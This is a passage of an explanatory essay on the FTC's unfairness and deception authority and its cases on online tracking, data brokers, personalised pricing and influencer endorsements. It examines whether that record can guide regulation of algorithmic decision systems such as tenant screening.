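# The FTC's record on behavioural advertising, influencers and data security as a model for regulating algorithms

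## What the FTC can do, and why it is proposed as a model for algorithms

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US government agency that protects consumers against dishonest and harmful business practices. It also enforces the antitrust laws alongside the Department of Justice. Congress created it in 1914 and provided for five commissioners, whom the President appoints to staggered seven-year terms with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to the same party. Most of the agency's consumer cases rest on one clause of its founding statute, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce".

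Over roughly three decades, the FTC has used its authority over unfair or deceptive practices against websites that tracked people in ways they had promised not to, advertisers that hid their payments to endorsers, and companies that protected customers' data poorly. Some scholars and officials now want the agency to apply the same authority to algorithms that help decide who gets a loan, a rental or a job.

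The vagueness of the clause is deliberate. The 1914 Act banned only "unfair methods of competition", and its drafters refused to list them, because a list would have been endless to write, quickly out of date and easy to get around. In 1938 Congress added the words about unfair or deceptive acts, so that a cheated customer would have the same standing as a cheated competitor. It left the FTC to work out case by case what the words covered, with the courts free to overrule it. The FTC gave this account in a policy statement on unfairness that it sent to two senators in 1980. (A policy statement is a non-binding document in which the agency explains how it reads the law and intends to enforce it.)

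### Deception and unfairness

The definition of deception comes from a similar letter, which the FTC (1983) sent to the chairman of a House committee over the dissent of two commissioners. The first of its three elements is that a seller must say, omit or do something likely to mislead. A shop meets this element if it advertises a cheap television it never means to sell, to steer customers to a more expensive one. The FTC need not show that the advertisement misled anyone.

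The FTC judges a message by how a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would understand it. A baker in Ohio can call his pastry Danish even if a few people believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. When a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand the message. Small print does not necessarily correct a false headline, because a reasonable reader may read only the headline.

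The point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people choose or do, such as whether a used car has been in a crash. The FTC presumes materiality for express claims, and generally for claims about safety, cost or whether a product works. It does not require separate proof of injury, because people who would have chosen differently had they known the truth have already been harmed.

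A practice can be unfair without involving a false statement. Under the test now codified at 15 U.S.C. 45(n), a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, if they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. The loss can be small for each person if enough people suffer it, as when a phone company adds an unexplained two-dollar charge to a million bills. Distress and offence ordinarily do not count. As an example of an injury that people could not avoid, the commissioners in 1980 cited a 1961 court case about a furnace company whose servicemen took home furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services. The FTC also weighs the injury against the practice's benefits, which protects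 many ordinary trade-offs. A seller who leaves complex technical data off a product makes comparison harder but may also charge less for it, and if buyers benefit overall, the practice is lawful. The FTC considers the burdens a remedy would impose as well, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

The FTC adopted this test under pressure from Congress. In 1964 it had said it would consider whether a practice injured consumers, offended public policy or was unethical. According to a 2003 FTC paper by Howard Beales, then head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, the commissioners began in the 1970s to use unfairness to legislate against whatever they saw as violations of public policy, which alarmed Congress. The 1980 statement put consumer injury first and dropped the ethical test as redundant, though the commissioners still thought that a sufficiently clear public policy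 could sometimes settle a case by itself. In 1994 Congress wrote the injury test into the statute and tightened it. The statute, in the official text on govinfo, allows the commissioners to treat public policy as evidence but not as the "primary basis" of a finding. An argument that a practice offends the spirit of the civil rights laws can therefore support an unfairness case but is not enough on its own.

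According to Beales, the agency then overcorrected and hardly used its unfairness authority in the 1990s, returning to it only around the time of his paper. Deception was the safer legal basis, and most of the early internet cases relied on it.

### From investigation to penalty

Suppose an online shop promises never to sell its customers' addresses, and then sells them. The FTC will probably learn of it from a complaint or a newspaper, because its staff is small. In 2012 it had a little over 1,100 people for antitrust and consumer protection together. The investigation is normally secret. Its main instrument is the civil investigative demand, a compulsory request that can obtain documents and testimony, as a subpoena can, but can also require a company to answer questions in writing (FTC, 2025). The shop may ask the commissioners to narrow or withdraw the demand. If it refuses to comply,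 the FTC has to go to a federal district court, and the shop risks punishment only if it then defies the court.

When the commissioners have "reason to believe" that the shop has broken the law, and think a case would serve the public interest, they can issue a complaint, which is only an accusation. The shop can fight it before an administrative law judge inside the agency, then appeal to the commissioners, then ask a federal court of appeals to review their decision. The court must accept the commissioners' findings of fact if evidence supports them. The FTC can also bypass its own tribunal and ask a district court for an injunction.

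Most companies settle with the FTC rather than fight a complaint. They sign a consent order, which binds them for years without an admission of wrongdoing, and give up the right to have a court review it. The FTC publishes the proposed order, normally takes public comments for thirty days, and then decides whether to make it final. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) examined 154 of the agency's privacy complaints and found that all but six had a settlement attached.

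The main term of a consent order is a ban on repeating the conduct in the complaint. The order may also require the company to delete data it should not have collected, notify its customers, write down and run a privacy or security programme, hire an independent assessor every two years, keep records for inspection, and tell the FTC before it merges or goes bankrupt. In 86 of the cases that Solove and Hartzog examined, parts of the order lasted twenty years. The terms vary a good deal. FrostWire, whose file-sharing software had left many users' files open to the public, had to send out a patch for its old versions, report to the FTC for three years and keep records for six.

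A company that violates a final FTC order owes a civil penalty for each violation, and each day of continued disobedience counts as a separate violation. The statute caps the penalty at $10,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments had raised to $16,000 by the time Solove and Hartzog wrote. The FTC still adjusts the cap every year.

For the original misconduct, by contrast, the shop would usually pay no fine. Section 5 makes unfair and deceptive practices unlawful, but Congress attached civil penalties only to narrower, more clearly defined offences. A company may owe a penalty if it breaches a final order, if it breaches a formal FTC rule that it knew or should have known forbade its conduct, or if it knowingly copies a practice that the commissioners have condemned in a fully litigated case against someone else. Other statutes that the FTC enforces, such as those on children's online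 privacy and credit reports, allow penalties for a first violation. The limits on penalties under Section 5 are defensible, because "unfair" is so general that a company can hardly know in advance all that it covers. An order sets out particular duties, so the company has no excuse for breaching them. But the limits also mean that the main consequence for a first offender is the order itself, since the FTC's power to win refunds for consumers is limited too.

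### The proposal to use Section 5 on algorithms

An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people, for example on loans, rentals, prices or security alerts. Anthony DiResta and Zachary Sherman, two lawyers, noted in The Journal of Federal Agency Action (2023) that the FTC has used the term for systems that "may or may not involve" AI. They also noted that, in a 2022 report to Congress, the FTC put more weight on a tool's effects on people than on whether the tool fits a definition.

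*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) collects cases of harm done by faulty algorithmic tools. Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases, and one of the people it accused went bankrupt before the state cleared him two years later. RealPage's tenant-screening product wrongly attached an arrest record to Davone Jackson, who lost his chance at low-income housing and spent nearly a year in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter. RealPage's product is the more natural target for a consumer protection agency because it was sold commercially, while Michigan's system served a state government.

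Jackson's case also shows why Section 5 attracts reformers. He had bought nothing from RealPage and could not inspect the report before the landlord acted on it. An injury of this kind looks substantial and hard to avoid. Raji and colleagues add that if a product does not work, it has few benefits to weigh against its harms, and their examples suggest that many deployed systems do not work.

The most direct statement of the proposal is *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (Slaughter, Kopec and Batal, 2021), which Rebecca Kelly Slaughter co-wrote while she was one of the FTC's five commissioners. Slaughter, Kopec and Batal argued that the FTC had spent a century applying general language to new problems and urgently needed to do so again. They sorted the harms by cause. Some come from bad design: faulty data, faulty conclusions drawn from the data, or a failure to test. In 2020, for example,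 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its school-leaving exams and predicted marks partly from each school's past results, which probably harmed strong students at weaker schools badly. Other harms can come from systems that work as intended. A lender's software may sort people by a seemingly neutral trait that acts as a proxy for race, a platform may use algorithms to harvest personal data and hold users' attention, and a dominant firm may use them to disadvantage its rivals.

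Slaughter and colleagues regarded the civil rights laws as the obvious place to start with discrimination. But they noted that not every agency can enforce those laws, and that discrimination, already hard to prove, is even harder to prove when nobody can see how the software reached its result. So they looked to consumer protection for additional tools. A vendor that claims without evidence that its hiring software picks the best candidates commits an ordinary deception. A company may be acting unfairly if it secretly records people to feed an algorithm, or uses an algorithm to shut people out of an opportunity because of their race or sex. They were also enthusiastic about algorithmic deletion, an order to destroy models built from wrongly obtained data, which the FTC had just imposed on the photo-storage company Everalbum.

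They called unfairness "an imperfect tool" because the FTC would have to prove that consumers could not avoid the harm and that no benefit outweighed it. The FTC would also have to show what injury an unequal outcome had caused, which was already difficult. They also wanted new rules and legislation.

The FTC's record in privacy gives the proposal more support than the words "unfair" and "deceptive" would alone. The United States regulates personal data sector by sector, with one statute for health records and another for video rentals, and in 2014 no federal statute directly protected the data that an ordinary retailer held. But most large companies had published a privacy policy, and a false promise in a privacy policy is a deception, so the FTC acquired a very wide jurisdiction almost by accident. Solove and Hartzog counted more than 170 privacy complaints and only one resulting judicial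 opinion. They argued nevertheless that the settlements had become the functional equivalent of common law, which judges build up case by case. In their account, the FTC began by holding companies to their promises. It then grew more specific about what it expected, incorporated good industry practice into its standards, set some minimum protections that did not depend on any promise, and acted against companies that had only helped others do wrong.

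Part of the evidence that people paid attention to the FTC's consent orders comes from Chris Wolf, who ran the privacy practice at the law firm Hogan Lovells. He said he read every order as soon as it came out. He reasoned that companies that did what the FTC had complained of could expect an investigation, and that other companies could use the security or privacy programme in an order as an outline. His testimony is good evidence that he followed the orders closely, but it is harder to know how far his clients then changed their conduct.

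Michael Atleson, an FTC attorney, told DiResta and Sherman that the agency was working out its law on harm from AI products the way it had worked out what counts as "reasonable" data security. In each case, it would ask whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether the company could have done anything about it.

### Whether settlements can stand in for law

A consent order is legally a contract that binds only the FTC and the company that signs it. The FTC can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly copy a condemned practice, but the 1994 Act that set the unfairness test excluded practices condemned only in a consent order. A company that reads a rival's settlement and does the same thing therefore owes no penalty under that provision.

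A company's decision to sign a settlement does not show that the FTC was right. Solove and Hartzog themselves list the reasons for signing, and most have little to do with the merits. Litigation costs more than settling, which usually involves no payment. A company that settles also avoids the embarrassment of admitting anything. Challenging the FTC used to look unpromising because courts deferred to an agency's reading of its own statute, but the Supreme Court abandoned that general doctrine in 2024. A court ruling is stronger evidence that the FTC was right, because an opponent has tested its argument before the judge decides.

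Critics have concluded that companies lack fair warning. Solove and Hartzog quote Michael Scott, who described the FTC's data security complaints as "seemingly filed at random", and cite Gerard Stegmaier and Wendell Bartnick, who doubted that the agency was giving the notice the Constitution requires. In 2014 Joshua Wright, then a commissioner, and Jan Rybnicek, an attorney adviser at the agency, attacked the common law method and called for formal guidelines. They were writing about the competition half of Section 5, but according to *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, a PogoWasRight blog post about their article, they also disputed Solove and Hartzog's thesis. The Mercatus Center's *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases* urged the agency to get "closer to a true common law approach", which implies that it did not yet have one. Two companies, the hotel group Wyndham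 and the laboratory LabMD, eventually challenged the agency over data security, which led Hartzog and Solove to write a second article on how far the FTC's power extends.

Solove and Hartzog grant that the analogy with common law has limits. They answer the charge of randomness by arguing that the FTC's demands developed in a direction a careful lawyer could follow. That seems right as far as it goes, and it may be enough to influence companies. But David Vladeck, a former director of the consumer protection bureau, told them that his staff would not have brought a close case on data security. If so, the settlements show which conduct was hard to defend, and are much less help to a company with a reasonable defence. Automated decision systems will probably produce many close cases, because every such system makes some errors and people can reasonably disagree about how many are too many.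 A company whose whole business is a scoring model also has more to lose from an order than a shop that has to correct its privacy policy, and may be more willing to fight.

So the precedents in behavioural advertising, influencer marketing and data security need examining one at a time, with the same three questions for each. The first is what counts as a wrong. In Davone Jackson's case, would the FTC need a false promise, or would a careless match with a stranger's arrest record be enough? The second is who is liable: the landlord who relied on the report, the company that produced it, or a developer that supplied the software. The third is what the FTC can order those liable to do about it.

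## Behavioural advertising: from broken promises to limits on using personal data

Behavioural advertising means choosing adverts for people from a record of what they have done online. DoubleClick, an advertising company, was doing this on a large scale by the late 1990s. Websites left space on their pages for DoubleClick to fill. When somebody opened a page, their browser fetched an advert from DoubleClick's computers, along with a cookie, a small text file containing a unique number. If the same browser later opened another website that used DoubleClick, it sent the number back, so DoubleClick could tell that one browser had visited both sites, even if nobody had clicked on anything. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy campaign group, reported that DoubleClick was tracking people on more than 11,000 websites and had collected roughly 100 million profiles (EPIC, 2000).

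The record becomes a profile once the company draws conclusions from it. A browser that has opened several reviews of pushchairs probably belongs to someone expecting a baby, so the software shows it an advert for cots. This is an automated decision about a person, but usually a trivial one, because a wrong guess wastes a little of the advertiser's money and does not harm the person. The FTC has therefore had little reason to challenge the choice of advert. Its cases concern how companies obtained the record, what they told people about it, and who else received it.

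### Promises about tracking

The FTC's first internet privacy case, in 1998, involved GeoCities, where more than two million members kept personal home pages. The sign-up form marked some questions, such as income and marital status, as optional. The FTC alleged that GeoCities had promised not to release the optional answers without permission and had then disclosed them to outside marketers. GeoCities had also told children that it ran a club and some contests itself, when outside volunteers ran them and kept the children's details. The FTC charged all of this as deception. GeoCities settled without paying anything. The consent order required it to post a clear privacy notice, get parents' consent before collecting information from children of 12 and under, and offer to delete existing members' data. The FTC did not allege that giving marketers people's incomes was wrong in itself, so GeoCities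 could apparently have kept sharing adults' incomes if its notice had said so.

The DoubleClick inquiry showed the same limit. In November 1999 DoubleClick merged with Abacus Direct, which held names, addresses and records of catalogue purchases. DoubleClick planned to attach those names to its anonymous browsing profiles. EPIC complained to the FTC in February 2000. It argued that the plan was deceptive, because DoubleClick's earlier privacy policies had promised anonymity, and that linking records without people's knowledge was also unfair. DoubleClick's chief executive soon called the plan a mistake, and the company dropped it.

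FTC staff closed the inquiry in January 2001. In a letter quoted in Pinsent Masons' *FTC drops privacy investigation of DoubleClick*, they said they had found no sign that DoubleClick had used personal information "for purposes other than those disclosed in its privacy policy". The abandoned merger of the data was a major factor in the decision, according to E-Commerce Times' *U.S. Ends DoubleClick Privacy Probe*. InternetNews' *FTC Ends DoubleClick Privacy Investigation* reported that staff also said closing the case did not necessarily mean DoubleClick was innocent. But staff had judged the company against its own policy and did not test EPIC's unfairness argument.

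By 2009 the FTC was asking more of companies, though it still relied on claims of deception. According to the FTC, Sears had paid customers $10 to install "research" software that it said would track their "online browsing", but the software recorded nearly everything they did on the internet, including secure sessions with other companies' websites, and some things they did offline. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2009) explains that Sears disclosed this only in a lengthy user licence agreement. Hunton's *Sears Settles FTC Enforcement Action Regarding Consumer Tracking* notes that the FTC acknowledged the software worked substantially as the licence described, but still alleged deception because people saw the full description only at the end of a long registration. The order required Sears to destroy the data. If Sears distributes tracking software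 again before the order expires in 2029, it must describe the tracking on a screen separate from the licence and get users' express consent before installation.

Chitika, another advertising network, let people opt out of tracking through a cookie placed in their browser, but from at least May 2008 until February 2010 the cookie expired after ten days, according to the FTC (2011). The company had not told people how long the opt-out would last. The FTC argued that an offer to opt out implies a "reasonable period of time" and that ten days is not reasonable, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Reaches Settlement with Online Advertiser Chitika on Opt Outs*. The FTC's final order requires every targeted Chitika advert to link to an opt-out that lasts at least five years. Chitika also had to destroy the identifiable data it had gathered while the opt-out was defective, and to warn people that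 their earlier choice had not worked. With both Sears and Chitika, the FTC went well beyond the company's literal words and enforced what an ordinary person would have taken them to mean.

Google paid far more in 2012, settling FTC charges for $22.5 million without admitting liability. Apple's Safari browser blocked most tracking cookies by default, and Google had told Safari users that this setting would keep them out of its targeted advertising. The FTC alleged that Google then used an exception in Safari's blocking to place its cookies anyway. This allegedly breached a 2011 consent order over Google's Buzz social network, which forbade the company to misrepresent how far users controlled their information. Without that order, the FTC probably could not have fined Google at all. The FTC's much larger penalty against Facebook in 2019 also depended on an earlier order.

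The broken-promise cases were easy to prove because the FTC only had to compare a company's privacy policy with what it did. But a company faced much less risk of enforcement if it promised nothing or wrote a policy vague enough to cover everything.

### Tracking without consent as an unfair practice

A practice can be unfair even if the company made no promise about it. Vizio's televisions identified what was on the screen, second by second, and sent the information to Vizio, which sold it. The FTC and New Jersey sued in February 2017, and Vizio settled for $2.2 million. A footnote in the FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) describes the unfair practice as collecting sensitive viewing activity without consent and contrary to what consumers expected, and sharing it with others. Maureen Ohlhausen, then the FTC's acting chair, voted for the settlement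 but questioned whether this kind of tracking causes the "substantial injury" that the statute requires. Her doubt was reasonable, since distress ordinarily does not count and it is hard to identify a viewer who lost money because of the tracking.

Vizio was not quite the first case of its kind. The same footnote lists complaints against Showplace in 2013 and Aaron's in 2014 over hidden monitoring software on rented computers. In the Aaron's complaint, the FTC pointed out that the renters could not avoid the harm because the collection was surreptitious. Secret tracking therefore meets the second part of the unfairness test. But under this argument, much of the unfairness disappears if the company tells people plainly and they agree, so a good deal of what looks like a rule against using certain data only prohibits using it without consent.

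The FTC applied the theory to health data in 2023. GoodRx, which helps people find discounts on prescription drugs, had sent Facebook, Google and others information about the medicines its users looked up, and had used it to target them with adverts. BetterHelp, an online counselling service, had passed on customers' email addresses in a way that revealed they were seeking therapy. The FTC accused both companies of breaking their promises and, as a separate wrong, of sharing health information for advertising without express consent. GoodRx paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million, which the FTC could demand only because a separate rule on breaches of health records allows such penalties. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million for refunds. Both companies accepted a ban on sharing health information for advertising, even with a customer's consent. GoodRx's ban is permanent, and BetterHelp's order runs until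 2043.

Location data made the potential harm more serious. Many apps record a phone's location, and data brokers buy and resell those records. Knowing where a phone is at night and during the day can be enough to identify its owner, and the records may also reveal visits to a clinic or a shelter. In 2024 the FTC announced settlements with four firms in this trade: X-Mode, InMarket, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla.

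Another broker, Kochava, fought the FTC in court after the agency sued it in August 2022. The following May, Judge Lynn Winmill dismissed the complaint because the FTC had not alleged that Kochava's sales created a "significant risk" of concrete harm, but he let the agency try again, as White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data* recounts. The FTC filed a more detailed complaint that June, and Winmill allowed it to proceed in February 2024. He accepted that the sales might injure people by exposing them to stalking or discrimination, and that a serious enough invasion of privacy might be a substantial injury in itself. The second point partly answers Ohlhausen's doubt. Winmill ruled only that the FTC could try to prove its case, and the parties settled before any trial. Still, Kochava had contested the FTC's theory before a judge, which rarely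 happens in privacy cases.

The settlement, which the FTC filed on 4 May 2026, bars Kochava and its subsidiary from selling sensitive location data without consent. They must also assess their suppliers, according to Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026). Hughes reports in *Kochava settlement with US FTC narrows definition of sensitive locations* (2026) that the order defines sensitive places more narrowly than the FTC's other settlements with data brokers and lasts for a shorter time. Kochava may have won somewhat better terms by fighting the case. In June 2026 Proskauer still described the order as proposed, but the Yale Journal on Regulation treats it as final from May.

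In December 2024, Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, agreed that Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla had broken the law by selling precise location data without checking that people had consented to its collection. He dissented from the counts that treated sorting people into sensitive categories as unfair in itself. In his view, the FTC Act can require consent before a firm acquires data, but it does not restrict the conclusions a firm draws from data it acquired lawfully. Automated decision systems mostly draw conclusions about people from data, so on his reading the FTC can police the data that goes into them but has much less authority over how they score people.

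The General Motors case comes closest to decisions that affect people's finances. GM's OnStar service recorded how and where people drove through a feature called Smart Driver. The FTC alleged that GM used a misleading enrolment process and sold the data without consent. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Finalizes GM OnStar Order Over Geolocation Data Practices* explains that some of the data went to consumer reporting agencies that insurers use. A record of hard braking could therefore reach a company setting the driver's premium. The FTC pleaded both deception and unfairness, and made the order final in January 2026. GM may not give driving or location data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, and for twenty years it must get express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from its cars, with some exceptions. GM paid no financial penalty, ArcaMax reported.

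The order cuts off one source of the data insurers use to set prices but does not limit how they set them. An insurer that got the same information with the driver's consent could use it in the same formula. GM could also resume supplying it after five years if its customers consented.

### Notice and choice

Most of these orders try to restore what privacy lawyers call notice and choice, in which a company tells people what it does with their data and they decide whether to accept it. The advertising industry has long promised to provide this voluntarily. In 2000 DoubleClick and other networks agreed to guidelines through the Network Advertising Initiative. EPIC and more than a dozen other groups objected to the guidelines, which EPIC described as a bargain in which the FTC agreed to drop further investigations.

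In February 2009 FTC staff published their own principles for the industry. Websites were to explain behavioural advertising clearly and let people refuse it. Companies were to secure the data and keep it only as long as they needed it. They were to get express consent before using sensitive data for advertising, or before using any data in ways that broke the promises they made when collecting it. The principles did not cover adverts based only on a visitor's activity on the same site, or only on the page the person was reading. Trade associations issued a similar code that July. Neither the principles nor the code was binding, although a company that publicly promised to follow the code and didn't would have committed an ordinary deception.

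The trouble with notice is that people, understandably, don't read it. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) that an American internet user would need about 200 hours a year to read the policy of every website they visited. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and nearly all the students missed a term that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. Students in an experiment may be more careless than people with something at stake. But the FTC cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 67% of Americans said they understood little or nothing about what companies did with their data, up from 59%.

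Defenders of disclosure reply that people's preferences differ. Some of Sears's customers would presumably have taken the $10 even if Sears had told them everything, and a ban on such software would have denied them a deal they wanted. Even a policy that customers don't read is useful, because journalists and rival companies can read it and the FTC can hold the company to it.

This is a good reply where people lose little by refusing and can see roughly what they are giving up. People who turned Sears down missed out on $10, but a tenant who refuses a landlord's screening software probably loses the flat. Most of the people in a location broker's files had never heard of the broker, so they had no chance to refuse.

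### Personalised pricing

Companies can also use behavioural data to set what a person pays. In 2024 the FTC ordered several companies to hand over documents for a study of what it then called surveillance pricing. These companies were intermediaries that retailers hire to adjust their prices. The commissioners approved the orders 5-0, according to Alston & Bird (2026).

In January 2025 the FTC published its staff's initial findings, based on documents from six intermediaries, including Mastercard and McKinsey. Retailers could set prices using a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements, or items left in an online basket. The intermediaries had at least 250 clients. In one of the staff's examples, software classifies a shopper as a new parent and fills the first page of results with more expensive baby thermometers. Each thermometer might cost everyone the same, so this is close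 to ordinary targeted advertising, except that the shopper may well pay more.

That example and all the others are hypothetical, because the FTC may release such material only in aggregated or anonymous form. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study* quotes the staff as also disclaiming "any assessment as to whether anyone has engaged in illegal conduct". Ferguson and another commissioner dissented from the release. The study is decent evidence of what the tools can do, but weak evidence of how often shoppers pay more because of them. In August 2026 the FTC, by then under Ferguson, conceded that the extent of the practice "is not well understood".

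In its proposed policy statement on personalised pricing, which it defines as setting prices from an analysis of consumers' personal data, the FTC conceded that Congress had not given it authority to ban the practice outright. It proposed a duty to disclose instead. Where people reasonably expect a price not to depend on their personal data, the seller should tell them clearly that it does, on what basis, and which types of data it used. Calling a price "specially selected" is not enough, but a shop would probably meet the duty by explaining, accurately and completely, that it estimated the customer's willingness to pay from earlier purchases through the same account. Loans and insurance are different because people already expect those prices to reflect individual risk.

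The FTC offered its two usual theories, deception and unfairness. Under the first, the seller misleads a shopper by staying silent when he assumes that everyone is offered the price on the screen, and knowing otherwise would affect where he shops. Under the second, the higher price is an injury that he cannot avoid if he doesn't know about it. The FTC added that sellers may also break the law if they use personal data without verifying that people consented to its collection for pricing. This extends the reasoning of the location cases from the broker to the business that uses the data.

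The statement would not be legally binding, and the FTC would still have to prove a violation in each case. Comments closed on 25 September 2026, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version.

Consumer Reports, the product-testing and advocacy group, welcomed the proposal but thought disclosure alone was not enough. Its policy analyst, Grace Gedye, argued that shoppers would also need to know whether their price was higher or lower than usual, and that they should not have to study a notice for every item in a basket. She wanted a ban on using individual data to personalise prices. Consumer Reports says Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey have enacted bans.

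The group had also asked nearly 400 people to shop for the same groceries on Instacart at the same time, and found price differences of up to 23% for some products. Instacart soon ended the programme responsible. Consumer Reports described these as pricing experiments, which can assign prices at random. Doing so requires no personal data, so the FTC's proposed disclosure duty would apparently not cover random prices, even though some shoppers would still pay more than others for the same product.

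Daniel Gilman, a former FTC official now at the International Center for Law & Economics, makes the opposite objection. In *Fine Print for Every Price*, Gilman (2026) disputes the FTC's claim that consumers become less likely to benefit as personalised pricing grows more sophisticated, and finds no such result in the research the agency cites. One of the cited studies, by Nicholas Buchholz and colleagues, used data from a European ride-hailing platform. Compared with uniform prices, personalised prices left 62.5% of riders better off and slightly lowered the average price. Riders were still slightly worse off on average, because those least sensitive to price paid more. Gilman also argues that disclosure is costly and can reduce the benefits of personalised pricing by changing how consumers behave.

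His reading of the research weakens the unfairness theory, under which the FTC must weigh benefits against injury. It weakens the deception theory less, because deception does not depend on whether consumers lose on average. If disclosure would change what shoppers do, as Gilman suggests, then failing to disclose comes close to the definition of a material omission.

Neither theory settles whether a practice is lawful once it has been honestly disclosed. One of the FTC's seven examples of suspect pricing without adequate disclosure is a ride-hailing company that charges more for a trip to hospital because its data suggest that the passenger has a life-threatening emergency. If the app explained this on screen, there would be no deception, and the FTC declined in a footnote to take a position on whether fully disclosed personalised pricing can be unfair. The statute leaves room to argue that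 it can, because a passenger in an emergency cannot reasonably avoid the charge. But the tracking cases offer little support for that argument, because nearly all of them were based on a false statement, concealment or a lack of consent. They would help Davone Jackson if a screening company had obtained his data covertly or lied about its accuracy, but much less if the landlord had told him exactly how the software worked and then turned him away.

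## Influencer marketing: disclosure duties and shared liability

Companies in the FTC's tracking cases mostly hid what they did with people's data, while those in its endorsement cases hid who had paid for a piece of advice. An influencer is someone with a social media following who can charge companies to recommend their products. Terry, Silberberg and Schmitz (2021), in *Throw the Book at Them*, put the industry at nearly $10 billion a year and the price of one sponsored post by Kylie Jenner at about $1 million. Even if everything in such a post is true, it can mislead people who take it for the influencer's unpaid opinion.

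Several parties usually produce an endorsement together, so these cases also show how the FTC divides responsibility among them. The agency would have to do the same with scoring software that one company builds, another sells and a third relies on.

### The duty to disclose a connection

The FTC's Endorsement Guides set out the duty to disclose. According to *Disclosure of material connections* (2025), in the Code of Federal Regulations, the duty applies when a connection between endorser and seller might affect how much weight people give the endorsement, and the audience would not reasonably expect that connection. A payment counts, and a free product, a job with the seller or a family tie can too. One of the Guides' examples is a tennis player who tells a talk-show host that her game has improved since a clinic operated on her eyes. If she has a contract to promote the clinic, she must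 mention it. She would not have to in a television advert, because viewers assume that advertisers pay the people who appear in their adverts.

Hiding an influencer's connection to an advertiser is deception by omission. People trust a friend's advice more than a salesman's, and a post that looks like ordinary conversation implies that nobody paid for it. This misleads reasonable readers about something that affects how much they trust the post, which is enough to meet the FTC's test for deception. The influencer's sincerity is no defence, because even someone who honestly likes the product may leave out a fault to please a client.

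The disclosure must also be clear, which the Guides define as hard to miss and easy for ordinary people to understand. The FTC's *Disclosures 101 for Social Media Influencers* (2019) tells influencers to put the disclosure in the endorsement itself, to use plain words such as "ad" or "sponsored", and to avoid vague ones such as "collab". Disclosures for videos should be in the video itself, not only in the description.

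The FTC issued the first of the Guides in 1975 and completed them in 1980. In 2009 it added examples about bloggers and explained that both the blogger and the advertiser could be liable. The 2023 revision, which the commissioners approved 3-0, extended the Guides to intermediaries such as advertising agencies and review brokers. In it, the FTC also told advertisers to instruct and monitor their endorsers, and to act when an endorser fails to disclose.

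The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) are not binding, although the Federal Register labels them a "Final rule". The law firm King & Spalding notes that the FTC issues them as "administrative interpretations", its own account of how Section 5 applies. An influencer owes no penalty merely for ignoring the Guides, and the FTC still has to prove that the particular post was deceptive.

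### Who is liable

A company could easily avoid the duty if hiring an intermediary to find influencers were enough to escape it. Machinima, which ran a network of gaming channels on YouTube, agreed to promote Microsoft's Xbox One console. It paid two video makers $15,000 and $30,000, and offered a larger group $1 for every thousand views, without requiring any of them to disclose the payments. The FTC brought its case against Machinima. The order, which became final in 2016, involved no payment, but it required Machinima to tell its influencers to disclose, check that they did, and refuse to pay those who didn't. FTC staff closed their inquiry into Microsoft and its advertising agency, partly because Microsoft already had a compliance programme and had acted quickly to correct the videos.

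Lord & Taylor, a department store chain, was the advertiser in a case the FTC settled in 2016. In 2015 it gave 50 fashion influencers the same paisley dress and paid them between $1,000 and $4,000 each to post, on the same weekend, a picture of themselves wearing it. The store approved the posts in advance and made sure they named the brand, but did not ask the influencers to disclose the payment. The pictures reached 11.4 million Instagram users and the dress sold out. Under the settlement, Lord & Taylor paid nothing and agreed to monitor its endorsers.

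In 2014, Warner Bros., through an agency, paid YouTube stars, including PewDiePie, from hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars to praise a video game. It asked them to put the disclosure in the text box below the video, where many viewers would have had to click "Show more" to see it. Warner Bros. had left the details to its agency, but the FTC charged the company and in 2016 again settled for an order without a payment. The order required Warner Bros. to monitor later campaigns itself or make sure that its agencies did.

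The FTC brought its first case against social media influencers in 2017. Trevor Martin and Thomas Cassell had posted videos of themselves winning on CSGO Lotto, a website where players of a shooting game gambled with decorations for their virtual weapons, without disclosing that they owned the site. They also paid other influencers between $2,500 and $55,000 to promote it, under contracts that forbade criticism. The order required Martin and Cassell to disclose such connections in future but did not make them pay anything. The FTC had acted against endorsers before, including the singer Pat Boone, who settled a case over an acne treatment in 1978. The 2017 case is a weak precedent against influencers who only take a fee, because Martin and Cassell also owned the business.

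In 2019 the FTC settled with Devumi, which had sold fake Twitter followers to actors, athletes and others who wanted to look more popular, filling more than 58,000 orders. The order banned Devumi and its owner, German Calas, from selling fake social media influence. It also imposed a $2.5 million judgment on Calas, most of which the FTC agreed to suspend once he paid $250,000. The FTC's theory was that Devumi had given others a tool for deceiving people, and it later applied the same theory to the AI writing service Rytr.

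Teami claimed its teas could cause weight loss and fight cancer, and paid celebrities such as Cardi B to promote them on Instagram. Many of the posts mentioned the payment only in text that followers had to click "more" to see. The 2020 settlement imposed a $15.2 million judgment but suspended it once Teami paid $1 million. The unsupported health claims probably account for much of that sum. The FTC also sent warning letters to ten of the influencers.

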